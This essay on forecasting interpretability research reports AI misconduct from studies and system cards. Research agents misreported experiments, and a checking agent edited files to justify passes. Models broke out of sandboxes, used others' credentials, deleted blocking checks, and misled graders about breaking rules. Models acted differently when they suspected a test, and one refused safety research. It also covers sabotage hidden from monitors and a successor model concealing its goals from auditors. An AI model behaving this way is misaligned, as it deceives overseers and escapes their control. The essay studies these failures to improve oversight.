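A forecaster can enlarge a small sample of breakthroughs by adding cases from other fields, provided they are similar enough. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has studied sudden jumps in the performance of technologies. Recognising a jump requires a measure that goes back far enough to show what normal progress looked like. Interpretability doesn't have one yet, and whether a method counts as a jump can depend on what is measured. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might look like a huge jump in the number of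 concepts researchers can label but no jump in detecting harmful requests.

AI Impacts has also studied how long mathematical conjectures stay open. Conjectures have the advantage of a fixed statement and, usually, a clear answer. But people remember the ones that stayed open for years and forget those settled within a month, so a list of famous conjectures makes the typical wait look too long. Most of the historical waits also come from times when people did all the work.

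This class would suit a narrow question, such as when any explanation will score above zero on the strictest of Leo Gao's tests. It suits "understanding neural networks" much less well, since researchers disagree about what would count as understanding them. Even the narrow question differs from a conjecture, because years without a good explanation wouldn't show that none exists, whereas either a proof or a counterexample can settle a conjecture.

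Potts has seen several AI topics go from unfashionable to central, including neural networks and text generation. Reinforcement learning seemed to make the same shift almost overnight in 2022. These topics are the best fit of the outside reference classes because their researchers, incentives and publishing habits are similar to those in interpretability.

But Potts chose these examples because they succeeded, and calculating a base rate also requires the topics that stayed obscure. The conference data from Khanbayov and Kurban include those topics, but paper counts measure attention, not whether a method worked. Potts's examples are more useful as a warning against giving any line of research a near-zero chance of success, and the return to neurons supports that warning.

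Comparisons with older sciences are looser. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood why. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. If interpretability develops the same way, useful tools could arrive long before a general theory. Olah prefers to compare the field to cosmology in the early 20th century, partly because very rare features may be as hard to observe as dark matter. Each comparison is a single case, so neither can be used to estimate a rate of breakthroughs.

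### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

If nobody can predict breakthroughs, it may also be a mistake to choose research by its expected uses. One reader made this argument in reply to the December 2025 post in which Nanda's team explained its turn to practical tasks. The reader argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that it is almost impossible to say beforehand how the greatest discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. A rule that only allowed work likely to prove useful within ten years might have discouraged them.

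Other readers disagreed. One thought that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so researchers who can reduce risk that way should generally do so. Another pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. A third, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, said that the field's disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. That prediction deserves some credit, but most new methods disappoint, so someone can predict disappointment correctly without knowing which method will succeed.

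Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They think some researchers should pursue it, but expect too many to do so because it is enjoyable. As a compromise, they suggest that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. Researchers can choose the task afterwards, so they don't have to know in advance how the insight will be useful.

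The best argument for this is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks than it had from improving their reconstructions. Researchers could have run some of those tests earlier without having predicted SAEs.

The example of Newton and Darwin leaves out the many curious people whose ideas led nowhere. It shows that a great discovery can have unforeseeable uses, but not that curiosity alone reliably leads to one. As the team says, persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great.

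The return to neurons supports both sides. No safety task required Cammarata to reconsider the cat-and-car neuron, and a strict demand for quick results might have discouraged him from spending months on old image models. But his essay left open whether readable neurons are useful. Less than six weeks later, Shone and Dunlap tested them on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These results are a better guide to the value of neurons than the argument over whether 70% or 90% of them have one meaning.

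Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, whose team did the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful while he is still exploring. Such tasks are similarly of little use for forecasting when the next good idea will come, but they can shorten the time it takes to find out whether an idea is good.

### What a forecaster can still predict

Problems have been easier to predict than solutions. Olah put superposition first among the field's problems in 2023, and Turner and colleagues were still working on it in 2026. A forecaster can therefore predict with some confidence that researchers will still be struggling to explain how a network's parts combine two years from now. They will also quite likely still use probes, which have held up well against newer tools.

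The delay between a method's introduction and a fair test of it is easier to measure than the wait for a new idea. *AxBench* compared SAEs with simple baselines 15 months after Anthropic's first SAE paper, while the paper that introduced NLAs already included an audit with and without the tool. Two methods are too few to show a trend, but more will make one easier to see. If the delay stays short, funders will spend less time on methods that don't work, however often new ones appear.

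Forecasters can also estimate the chance that a new method appears separately from the chance that it becomes reliable. Suppose a method that appears within two years has a 10% chance of becoming reliable enough for release testing by 2030. Multiplying this by the 19% to 95% chance that a new method appears in that time gives a 2% to 10% chance of both. If the chance of becoming reliable were 40%, the result would be 8% to 38%. Forecasters who have no idea when the next breakthrough will come can still improve the forecast by studying how long earlier methods took to get from a first paper to a developer's release tests, and how many never got that far.

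## How much will AI systems speed up the research?

The time that earlier methods took to mature will be a poor guide if AI systems take over much of the research. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a detailed scenario in which this happens. Even then, interpretability doesn't become clearly more useful than watching a model's behaviour until 2035, which some readers thought was much too late.

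### The argument over 2035

The announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's authors give this plan or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The 2035 date is therefore part of a scenario in which governments have deliberately slowed AI research, not a forecast for the world as it is.

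In the scenario, AI systems do the interpretability research. By 2035, researchers can often tell whether an AI is lying and sometimes trace why it made a decision.

One critic replied in an online discussion that this doesn't fit with the rest of the scenario, in which only half of Americans have jobs by 2033 and the median American receives $200,000 a year from the work of AI systems. The critic found it implausible that AI could replace half of human labour well before it made an enormous difference to interpretability. The scenario also assumes that, without the deal, AI would have been able to drive its own rapid improvement by about 2030, and systems that capable ought to be a great help in studying models.

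The plan partly explains this odd order. It prohibits runaway progress from automated AI research but lets AI spread through the rest of the economy, and Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate their own jobs last. But the critic's objection mostly stands, because the main purpose of the delay is to give safety research more time, so nobody in the scenario has much reason to hold interpretability back.

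The critic also pointed out that the field is young. The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates only from 2020, so a wait until 2035 would be longer than the field has existed, and only a handful of people worked in it for several of its early years. The critic expected the next three years to bring 1.5 to 6 times as much progress as the field's whole history just because more people are joining, and 4 to 80 times as much with help from AI.

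Another commenter agreed that the scenario probably understates interpretability, but only somewhat. They considered tools that read a model's internals a bit useful in 2026, and expected them to be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035 if the scenario's slowdown happens. They expected much of the gain to come from methods that aren't really mechanistic. A third commenter wouldn't be surprised if AI became mildly superhuman at most of this research within a year or two.

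### A simple model of growing effort

The critic didn't publish a calculation, but a simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose that effort grows by a factor g each year, and that total progress equals all the effort so far raised to the power r. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles progress. If r is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort, because the easy discoveries come first. After six years of history, the next three years add

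progress added ÷ past progress = ((g⁹ − 1) / (g⁶ − 1))^r − 1

If g is 2 and the first year's effort is 1 unit, the first six years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 units, and the next three to 64 + 128 + 256 = 448, for a total of 511. If r is 1, the next three years bring 448 / 63 = 7.1 times the progress of the first six. If r is 0.5, total progress after nine years is the square root of 511 / 63, or 2.85, times the progress after six, so the last three years add 1.85 times the progress of the first six.

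The last column of the table assumes that AI multiplies the effort in each of the three years by ten.

| Yearly growth in effort (g) | Returns to effort (r) | Progress added, as a multiple of past progress | The same with tenfold AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.85 | 7.5 |

The critic's two ranges are close to the ranges in these two columns, so they are reasonable guesses for someone who expects AI to multiply effort about tenfold. But the top of the second range, 80 times the field's past progress, needs generous assumptions. If r is 0.5, AI would have to multiply effort more than 900 times to reach it, even with human effort doubling every year.

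Growth in effort is the easiest input to estimate. The number of interpretability papers on arXiv grew by a factor of about 1.75 a year between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, the three-year gain without AI would be 4.5 times past progress if r is 1 and 1.3 times if r is 0.5. But paper counts will become a worse measure of effort as agents write more of the papers.

Nobody knows r, because the field has no long-running measure of progress. The work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that r is low, since much effort brought little practical advantage over simple probes. Nick Cammarata's return to neurons suggests that one person re-examining old evidence can matter more than a lot of routine work. A single value of r can't represent that difference between kinds of work.

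The model also leaves out how far the tools still have to go. If the field were 1% of the way to reliable audits, another 7.1 times its past progress would take it to about 8%, while another 80 times would take it to 81%. If it were 10% of the way, another nine times its past progress would take it the rest of the way. So even if the critic is right about the rate, the more cautious commenter could be right that the tools will be only modestly useful in 2029.

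### What research agents can do now

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can test a claim about a model's internals by changing them. General coding agents such as Claude Code will already look for a circuit when asked.

*Mechanist* includes a collection of papers and also describes a team of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about a topic, tests them using a library of 32 interpretability methods, and checks whether the reported results come from experiments the agents completed. A person supplies the topic and can step in between rounds.

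*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do one common job, finding the SAE feature for a given concept. Each of ten agents worked on 20 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, choosing from 131,072 features. To find the feature for Portuguese, for example, an agent might write some texts in Portuguese and others in English about Portuguese, then look for a feature that responds only to the Portuguese texts. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features that experts had picked.

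| | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Separating texts with the concept from texts without it (0 to 100) | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept (0 to 100) | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were close to the experts at recognising a concept but far behind at finding a feature that changes what the model writes. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because some of their features came from a public list of features known to steer well, while the agents could measure how strongly features responded to their texts but couldn't try steering before submitting an answer. A steering tool would probably narrow the gap. Yuqiao Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements, which an extra tool wouldn't fix.

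Agents that did well on this benchmark tended to rank highly on a general index of AI ability (rank correlation 0.8). Interpretability agents should therefore improve as new models come out, even without specialized training.

Explaining circuits is harder to score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the parts of six previously studied circuits and asked it to work out what each part did. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per part, and its explanations agreed with the published ones often enough to look competitive with human experts.

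The researchers then found reasons to distrust that result. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had apparently memorised at least one of the published circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. One published analysis labelled an attention head as attending to the previous word fragment, but when the researchers tested it on 150 ordinary texts, that fragment received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published label would have lost marks.

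Letting the agent design its own experiments didn't consistently help either. A simpler system that wrote its explanation in one go from a fixed set of experimental results did about as well. All six circuits came from small or old models, so nobody knows whether more autonomy would help more on a problem that people haven't already solved.

### Who checks the agents?

By late 2025, according to Chenhao Tan, running experiments was no longer the bottleneck. The hard part was reviewing the agents' results and deciding whether to trust them. He gives the example of an agent whose report described an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a model, when its code contained none. His group built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to check research in three ways:

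1. Coherence: the code follows the plan, and the results support the conclusions.
2. Reproducibility: the code runs, and another agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
3. Generalizability: the finding also holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 research projects for reproducibility and coherence. AI agents had replicated published studies in ten of the projects and worked on open questions in another ten, and people had written the rest. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many of the failures were mundane, such as a missing package, and the human projects had them too.

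Others would have misled a reader. One agent tried to replicate the GPT-2 circuit that identifies who received a drink. It reported that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen parts of the model.

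Human judges who used the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 that the judges hadn't noticed. It agreed with the judges on more than 80% of the checks, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could only read the report or couldn't run the code. Reviewers who read only the paper, as most do, probably miss many failures.

Outside reviewers might have dismissed some of the 51 extra failures as false alarms. The three judges, who gave the agent's assessments an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, co-wrote the study, and only one of them examined each project.

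MechEvalAgent also needs checking. Early versions sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though their instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues nearly eliminated this with stricter prompts and limits on file access. Chenhao Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate this kind of agent.

### What would limit the speed-up

Checking matters so much because the steps that agents don't speed up limit how much faster research can go. Suppose a project takes a team ten weeks: six to write code and run experiments, three to check the results, and one to decide what to study. If agents do the first part 20 times faster, the project takes 4.3 weeks, which is only 2.3 times as fast. Even if agents did that part instantly, the project would take four weeks.

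Automated checking would help a lot. The judges in Bai and colleagues' study took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on the agents' projects. If checking were also 4.4 times faster, the invented project would take about two weeks, a fivefold speed-up. To reach the growth model's tenfold speed-up, agents would also have to take over some decisions about what to study.

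A lab could run hundreds of projects at once instead of speeding up each one. But it would quickly run out of reviewers' time, since a person who spends 2.2 hours checking each project can review about 18 in a 40-hour week.

Agents still have trouble with some of the judgement that research requires. Chenhao Tan describes one that "validated" a circuit by checking whether each part appeared in a list of parts it already had, without running any experiment. Choosing a worthwhile question is even harder. Adding researchers also doesn't guarantee progress. Psychology has had many intelligent, hard-working researchers for decades, and many of its findings failed when others tried to repeat them.

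Computing power is another constraint. Each experiment uses little of it on a model the size of GPT-2, but an agent that needs a dozen or more experiments for every part of a circuit uses a lot on a large commercial model. AI companies have the most computing power, but they can also use it to train new models or serve customers.

Researchers outside those companies may also lack suitable models to study. They can give their agents any open model, but not the weights of the most capable closed ones. Barez and colleagues note that research on how models develop needs checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), which are hard to obtain. Kokotajlo's group proposes making AI companies publish how they train their models, partly because that would greatly help safety research. A reader of the announcement objected that someone could use the published techniques to make existing open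 models dangerous.

### Can a model be trusted to study its successor?

So far the agents' failures look like ordinary mistakes and over-optimism. A more capable model might have goals of its own and conceal evidence of the same goals in the model it is examining. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by people alone probably wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years, if they "are in fact aligned" and aren't deceiving anyone. Interpretability is one of the tools people would want to use to check that condition.

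AI systems may become very useful for safety research at about the same time as they become dangerous. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by two of the scenario's authors for a company with only a short lead over its rivals. According to this summary, once AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold, models will be both very helpful for safety research and capable enough for deception to be a serious worry.

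Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of an automated system's explanations, perhaps 5%. For an SAE with a million features, that would be 50,000 explanations, which would take one person more than two years of full-time work at five minutes each. The review would give a very good estimate of how often the system makes ordinary mistakes.

Reviewing a 5% sample would protect much less against deliberate deception. If a model falsified only the ten explanations that revealed a hidden goal, the sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the reviewer would still have to notice that it was false. Barez and colleagues also suggest testing the system on features with known meanings and on features built to fool it. An older, less capable model could also repeat some of the work. It would be less likely to share the new model's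 goals, but it might fail to understand what it found.

### Would AI speed up model development just as much?

Faster interpretability research doesn't help much if model development speeds up by the same factor. Suppose that, at today's pace, reliable tools are ten years away and models dangerous enough to require them are four years away. If AI speeds up both fourfold, the models arrive in one year and the tools in two and a half. The gap shrinks from six years to a year and a half, but in both cases only 40% of the remaining work on the tools is done when the models arrive. The tools would be ready first only if AI sped up interpretability research more than 2.5 times as much as model development.

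There are also good reasons to expect AI to speed up model development more than interpretability research. Model developers can often see from a test score whether a change worked, while interpretability researchers may need to rerun a whole project to find out whether an explanation is true. The roadmap raises the serious possibility that AI will be comparatively bad at conceptual safety research that is hard to verify. It also predicts that at some point making AI smarter will no longer increase the amount of usable safety research, because people will have to slow the AI down until they understand its results. Kokotajlo, whose median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, says that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's.

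However, interpretability experiments usually cost far less than training a new leading model, and researchers can run many of them on existing models. The field is also small, so a company that moved a few per cent of its AI researchers from model development to interpretability might multiply the effort on interpretability several times while hardly slowing model development. The effect would depend on r and whether anyone could check that much extra work.

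A slowdown could change the ratio even if AI helped both kinds of research equally. In the scenario, countries stop developing more capable AI in the mid-2030s, once it outperforms top human experts, and keep using it for safety research. Interpretability researchers could then study the same generation of models for several years, whereas today a new generation often arrives before they have finished studying the previous one.

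## Are the tools keeping up with the models?

Interpretability tools have to work on the models companies are releasing now. A complete explanation of a model from 2022 would be a great scientific achievement but of little use to someone deciding whether to release a new model in 2026. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow. Amodei's race between interpretability and the models' intelligence is a race to close this gap in time. It is hard to tell which is ahead because nobody measures the two on the same scale.

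### Capability has an index and interpretability doesn't

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. As a rule of thumb, thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a five-point rise in that version roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task.

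If Epoch's points are worth about the same, 14 points are 2.8 doublings of the success rate, or a sevenfold increase (2^2.8 ≈ 7). If the best model completed a task once in 100 attempts, the best model a year later would complete it about seven times in 100. The rule can only work for hard tasks, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Epoch can build its index because many models have scores on the same tests, but interpretability tools rarely do. AxBench, MIB and AuditBench tested mostly different tools on different kinds of tasks, so there is little overlap for building a common scale.

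Even a good index can hide what matters for safety. On Anthropic's version, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 couldn't chain software exploits the way Mythos 5 could. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer restrictions. A single interpretability score could just as easily hide a complete failure to detect deception.

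### How long before anyone looks inside?

One possible measure is the delay between a model's release and the first useful internal examination of a model that strong, since dates are easier to compare than scores. An examination counts as useful here if researchers learned something specific about the model and then checked it by changing the model's internals or by comparing the finding with other evidence.

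| Model | Released | Internal examination | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy networks with five features | Trained for the study | Superposition, 2022 | None |
| GPT-2 Small | 2019 | Circuit for the names task, 2022 | About 3 years |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | SAE features, May 2024 | Under 3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | Attribution graphs, March 2025 | About 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Direction for being tested | None |
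| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Causes of several odd behaviours | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to a few partners | Unspoken suspicion of tests | None |

By this measure, the tools caught up with the models in 2025, when Anthropic began to publish useful findings about a leading model's internals on the day the model came out. But better access explains much of the improvement. Anthropic's researchers can study the inside of an Anthropic model during training, whereas outside researchers have to wait for an open model of the same strength.

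The early part of the trend is also debatable. In 2019, researchers were already visualising attention in language models of GPT-2's generation. Someone who counted that as useful would put GPT-2's delay at months instead of years.

Stricter standards give much longer delays. In May 2026, agents without access to the training data found the fault planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku in at most 15% of runs. By the standard of reliable detection, the delay for that model had reached 18 months by then and was still growing. On the strictest of Leo Gao's tests for a full explanation, every method still scored zero in 2025, so the delay for GPT-2 had reached about six years.

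A delay can also be expressed as the capability that models gain during it, which gives the two kinds of progress a rough common unit. At 14 points a year, the best models gain 21 points in 18 months. By thezvi's rule, a task that used to succeed once in 1,000 attempts would then succeed about 18 times in 1,000. The same delay may correspond to a larger gain in future, because Anthropic has concluded from its own index that progress has sped up steadily rather than in a single jump. So a forecaster should record both the length of the delay and how much the models improved during it.

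### What researchers found inside Opus 4.6

Developers release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 has some of the most detailed examples of interpretability used in release testing.

Anthropic rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers looked into whether the model had meant to mislead the user. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool, and that this earlier answer influenced what it wrote more than the tool's result did. The deception features became active only after the false report, which suggests that the model detected the discrepancy but hadn't planned to misreport the result.

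In the same audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated language switching in early versions of the model. In one case, a sleepless user wrote in English about drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Its activations represented Russian before it had read the word "vodka", and it still replied in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne. These results made them suspect the training data, where they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

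It is less clear which tool was responsible. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the readings to an activation oracle and an SAE feature, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the same investigation as a success for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The case is good evidence that internal readings can help diagnose a natural fault, but not that NLAs were necessary.

Bad training data caused another odd behaviour. While solving a geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated that the answer was 24, wrote 48, and output comments that it kept writing 48 by accident. Training had mistakenly rewarded 48. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem, so the model had probably memorised the wrong answer.

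The researchers also tried to find out how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. As with Sonnet 4.5, they found directions in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted them. Subtracting one of these directions moderately increased bad behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Subtracting random directions had much less effect. In separate tests of blackmail and sabotage, the rate of bad behaviour stayed near zero.

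Anthropic gives two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help real users with misuse than tests suggest, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a dubious request, in which case subtracting the direction removes a defence that would also work with real users. The experiment doesn't show which is right. Subtracting the direction also didn't remove all the suspicion. In the blackmail test, an activation oracle still found unspoken signs of it in a fairly high share of transcripts.

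### Which findings changed a decision?

Evidence from model internals came closest to informing a major decision with Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, Anthropic kept an early version out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours, which it had never done before. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks, including an automated audit in which they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The research leadership reviewed their findings before staff got access.

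Anthropic reports that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, when the company monitored the model in internal use. The auditors had found it hard to simulate very long working sessions, and a 24-hour limit had encouraged them to look for blatant failures.

Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in a short test. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would need a random sample of about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

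The table compares what followed from several internal findings.

| Internal finding | What followed |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested | Anthropic had reason to doubt a score of 0% for bad behaviour |
| Opus 4.6 assumed that some users were foreign | Researchers found faulty training data |
| Opus 4.6 had calculated an answer before using a tool | Researchers no longer thought it had planned to deceive |
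| Opus 4.6 represented some safety research as harmful | The finding supported their existing explanation of why it refused to help |
| Mythos Preview showed no coherent misaligned goals in the 24-hour review | Internal checks formed part of the case for letting staff use it |
| Mythos 5 represented its own reckless actions as transgressive | The finding added detail to a problem already visible in its behaviour |

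The findings about Sonnet's test score, the language errors and the rigged tool changed what researchers believed or did next. The findings about refusals and Mythos 5 were closer to illustrations. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released the models in June. Developers can know that a model represents an action as transgressive without knowing how to prevent the action.

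None of these findings stopped a release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small number of partners because of the model's hacking ability, which people could measure without examining its internals. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

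The internal checks may still have been useful, because a working check changes nobody's plans when it finds nothing wrong. To distinguish it from a check that doesn't work, outsiders would need to know how often such checks have found a serious problem that everything else missed. Mythos Preview's 24-hour review counts against the whole set of checks, but Anthropic doesn't blame interpretability in particular.

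The examples above all come from one company. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described three ways of measuring whether its models behave as intended: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and AI agents that hunt for faults. None of them, as described, depends on reading activations. At Google DeepMind, Nanda thinks interpretability could help after a model does something alarming, such as putting a security hole in monitoring code. The company would need to establish rigorously whether the model was confused or acting deliberately before people would respond properly. His team has also been reading transcripts from Gemini 3's training, which can reveal strange behaviour without access to the model's internals.

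### Models that recognise tests

Evidence from inside a model becomes more valuable when the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI reports that this ability grows with each generation. According to Infobae, stronger models notice artificial data and inconsistencies in simulated tools, even when testers build the simulation from real conversations. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6, while searching the web for obscure facts, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

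Recognising a test can make a model look safer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on a single task, but they make other improvements harder to interpret.

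For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model isn't supposed to leave. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this apparently rapid progress in safety might disappear in real use, because Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

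Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations from real coding sessions. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They succeeded in 61% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed what the test measured. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, they succeeded in only 23%, presumably because ignoring a suspicious message then seemed right. The test matched the real situations only approximately, but the result shows why developers need to know both whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

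The models in that study often wrote down their guesses, but interpretability is more useful when they don't. Anthropic used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested and found it in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations.

To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. Under that rule, even a 0.5% chance of a false mention in each explanation would cause 22% of transcripts to count by accident (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). But the same rule flagged under 1% of real conversations, so chance errors of that size can't explain the results. An NLA might still mistakenly describe a benchmark problem as a test just because it looks like one.

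Anthropic has since measured how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals connect its awareness of the test to a particular choice it made.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
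| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card and criticises how Anthropic presents them. They leave out transcripts in which the model noticed the test but the investigator saw no effect, so the total could be much higher than 43%. Anthropic also gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Hsu and Arnesen's results make this a serious omission, since the effect could go either way. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, would give at least a rough answer.

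The rise from 32% to 43% also comes from one of the few series that apply the same internal measurement to several commercial models. It probably reflects changes in the models more than in the tools, though a better tool might also find awareness that an older one missed.

### Can interpretability stand for safety tools in general?

The best argument for treating interpretability as representative of AI safety tools is that the other tools increasingly depend on it. If a model can recognise most tests, behavioural results need to be corrected, perhaps in a way that only internal evidence allows. A forecaster could then see interpretability as the limiting factor on how fast the other tools mature.

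Interpretability can also show when a model's written reasoning leaves something out. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos Preview's internals suggested that it was thinking about how a grader would score it, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one example in which the instructions prohibited macros (small stored programs), but the model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA explanations described that line as a way to mislead the grader.

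Such episodes may not be rare in the riskiest settings. In its summary of the Mythos 5 system card, the vendor Digital Applied (2026) reports that the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk. According to the summary, this awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

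The argument against tracking only interpretability is that other tools find most of the known problems and are improving independently of it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had AI models summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, which revealed that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made a task easier. OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. In AuditBench, too, the best results came from black-box tools. These methods benefit directly from more capable AI, because a better model is usually a better investigator.

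Behavioural tests also have problems that no interpretability tool would solve. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a test that counts refusals. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well while failing people in crisis. Developers have to choose a better measure to fix this, and knowing more about the model's activations wouldn't help much.

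Reading a model's written reasoning takes less work than reading its activations, and it has already affected what developers publish. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on tests of blackmail and other crimes. The model had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust its good behaviour in those tests.

Written reasoning also helps monitors catch sabotage. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without alerting a weaker model that watches it. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 46% when Opus could plan in a notepad hidden from the monitor.

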